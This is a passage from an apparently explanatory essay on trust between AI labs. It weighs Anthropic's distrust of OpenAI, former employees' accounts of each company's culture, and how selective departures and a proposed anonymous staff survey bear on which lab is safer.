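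Distrust could also reduce the good a lab does through its influence, the *s* in the entry model. Amodei's race to the top works only if rivals copy Anthropic's practices. Zarkesh wrote that leading by example is difficult "when you have alienated the people you are trying to influence".

Discounting a rival's efforts can also be reasonable. Suppose Anthropic's leaders think there is a 30% chance that a rival is serious about safety. If a serious rival would praise safety in public 90% of the time and an unserious one 70% of the time, praise should raise their estimate only to 36%. A disclosure that harms the rival's own interests is better evidence. If a serious rival would make one 50% of the time and an unserious one 10% of the time, it should raise the estimate to 68%. Leaders who barely change their minds after a rival takes a step that seems to harm its own interests are behaving as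 Zarkesh fears, unless they have good reason to think the harm was small.

### Older reasons for distrust

People at Anthropic had reasons to distrust OpenAI other than a need to justify their own work. Amodei has long feared that Altman and OpenAI would end up controlling the most powerful AI, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information. Some of his employees joked that he suffered from a derangement syndrome about Altman. The joke suggests that some staff thought his distrust was excessive and that not everyone at the company shared the same bias.

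Saunders lost trust in OpenAI's leadership while working on alignment there. He was disturbed that the first draft of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, did not say whether OpenAI would release a model it had placed at the highest risk level, "Critical". A senior executive asked Saunders and several others whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release such a model. They argued for a commitment not to release models at the two highest levels unless OpenAI could first reduce the risk, and Saunders credits OpenAI with making it.

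After he resigned, he learned that departing employees could lose vested shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised OpenAI. The company began to undo these terms only after they became public. He could not imagine such agreements coming from an organisation he would trust with AGI. Zarkesh also accepts that Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI has historical reasons. That distrust may have been justified when it formed, and it may have outlasted some of the conduct that caused it.

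### Defences from inside

Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, left the company in February 2026. Elliott reports in *AI safety boss claims 'world is in peril'* that Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Sharma's work critical to helping Anthropic "and other AI labs" become much safer than they would otherwise have been. If Perez is right, a safety-focused lab can reduce risk without winning the race. But people tend to be generous when colleagues leave, and Perez was praising one man's research, which might have been possible without Anthropic selling frontier models.

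Sharma was less positive. In his farewell post, quoted by The Decoder, he wrote that the organisation constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most", and that he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in wider society. Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, complained that the post had painfully few specifics. The post is evidence that he was unhappy, but not that any particular decision made a model less safe.

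Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, described in more detail how people inside the company responded to doubts. He worked there from late 2022 to May 2023, and the company had about forty people when he joined. At lunch one day, someone said that they had all come because they worried about extinction. A teammate of Vendrov's answered that some of them simply thought the technology was cool, and after an awkward pause the subject changed. When a sushi chef came to the office one evening, a co-founder objected that they were not there to get rich and should serve rice and beans instead.

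Vendrov soon doubted that the company's approach to alignment would work for much more capable systems, but he respected his colleagues and "swallowed" his doubts. He couldn't out-argue such clever people, and took this as a sign that he was wrong and needed to work harder and find better evidence. He warns that he is recalling a junior job from memory and remembers the emotional moments best. His story still shows how a group can appear to agree more than it does, even when nobody silences the doubters.

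### What a survey could add

Individual testimony can't show how common a belief is. In *AI #191*, thezvi relays that 58% of Anthropic's staff expect Claude to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2027. He thinks the share should have been above 95%. The figure suggests that the staff disagree about how fast AI will advance, but it doesn't measure whether they trust Anthropic more than its rivals. The Slack polls that METR examined don't measure this either, because they were about productivity.

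A more relevant survey would ask each lab's employees how likely a catastrophe would be if each of the leading labs built advanced AI first. How the answers differed between labs would matter more than the average. Suppose three labs have equal numbers of staff, 70% of each lab's staff name their own lab as the safest, and the rest split their answers evenly between the other two. Then a third of all the answers are right, whichever lab is the safest, which is no better than guessing.

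If employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind tended to name Anthropic instead of their own lab, that would be much stronger evidence that Anthropic is safer. Answers from people who, like Coxon, had worked at two labs would be especially useful. An outside group would have to run the survey and guarantee anonymity to get honest answers, because an employee who rated a rival as safer would be questioning her employer's reason for existing.

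### Who leaves and who stays

Employees who resign and publish their reasons are not typical. Zarkesh says that few people leave Anthropic, and most people who change jobs do not write open letters. Three or four critical accounts could come from a company where almost everyone is content, or from one where many people have doubts but keep quiet.

Departures can also make a lab's staff more united without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 20% of employees doubt that the lab does more good than harm. If 30% of the doubters leave each year, compared with 5% of the others, and the lab hires nobody, only about 9% of the remaining staff will be doubters after three years. Similarly, Saunders reports that many or all of the people at OpenAI who spoke against releasing Critical models later left.

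Those who stay have reasons to agree with the company. They own its shares, their friends work there, and if they disagreed, they would have to live with the thought that their work was harmful. Saunders thinks decisions to take large risks should not be left to people who have spent years building something and making it safe. The experiments on moral self-enhancement suggest that such people would overrate their own conduct even without money at stake.

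Former employees also have motives for believing their own accounts. Zarkesh quit his job because he doubted Anthropic, and would have found it uncomfortable to learn that his doubts were groundless. He says that hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media strengthened some of his reservations. But people at rival labs may be biased as well, since an OpenAI employee, for example, has little reason to tell him that Anthropic was right about OpenAI.

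The testimony is strongest where people who drew opposite conclusions agree on the facts. Coxon and Hubinger both report that people at Anthropic sincerely think AI could kill everyone. Coxon and Zarkesh both report that distrust of rivals is a large part of the company's reason for racing, but their agreement is weaker evidence because both are critics and Coxon's post was very widely read before Zarkesh wrote his letter. "Pacing the Frontier" came from employees of four labs, so concern about the pace of development is not limited to people who resign.

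Zarkesh advises his former colleagues to talk to more people outside Anthropic, as he did. IT Home reports that while he worked there, he called the culture a "hive mind" but did not see that its distrust might be turning important partners into enemies. Employees who took his advice would learn more about rival labs, as long as they remembered that those labs have their own reasons to seem safe.
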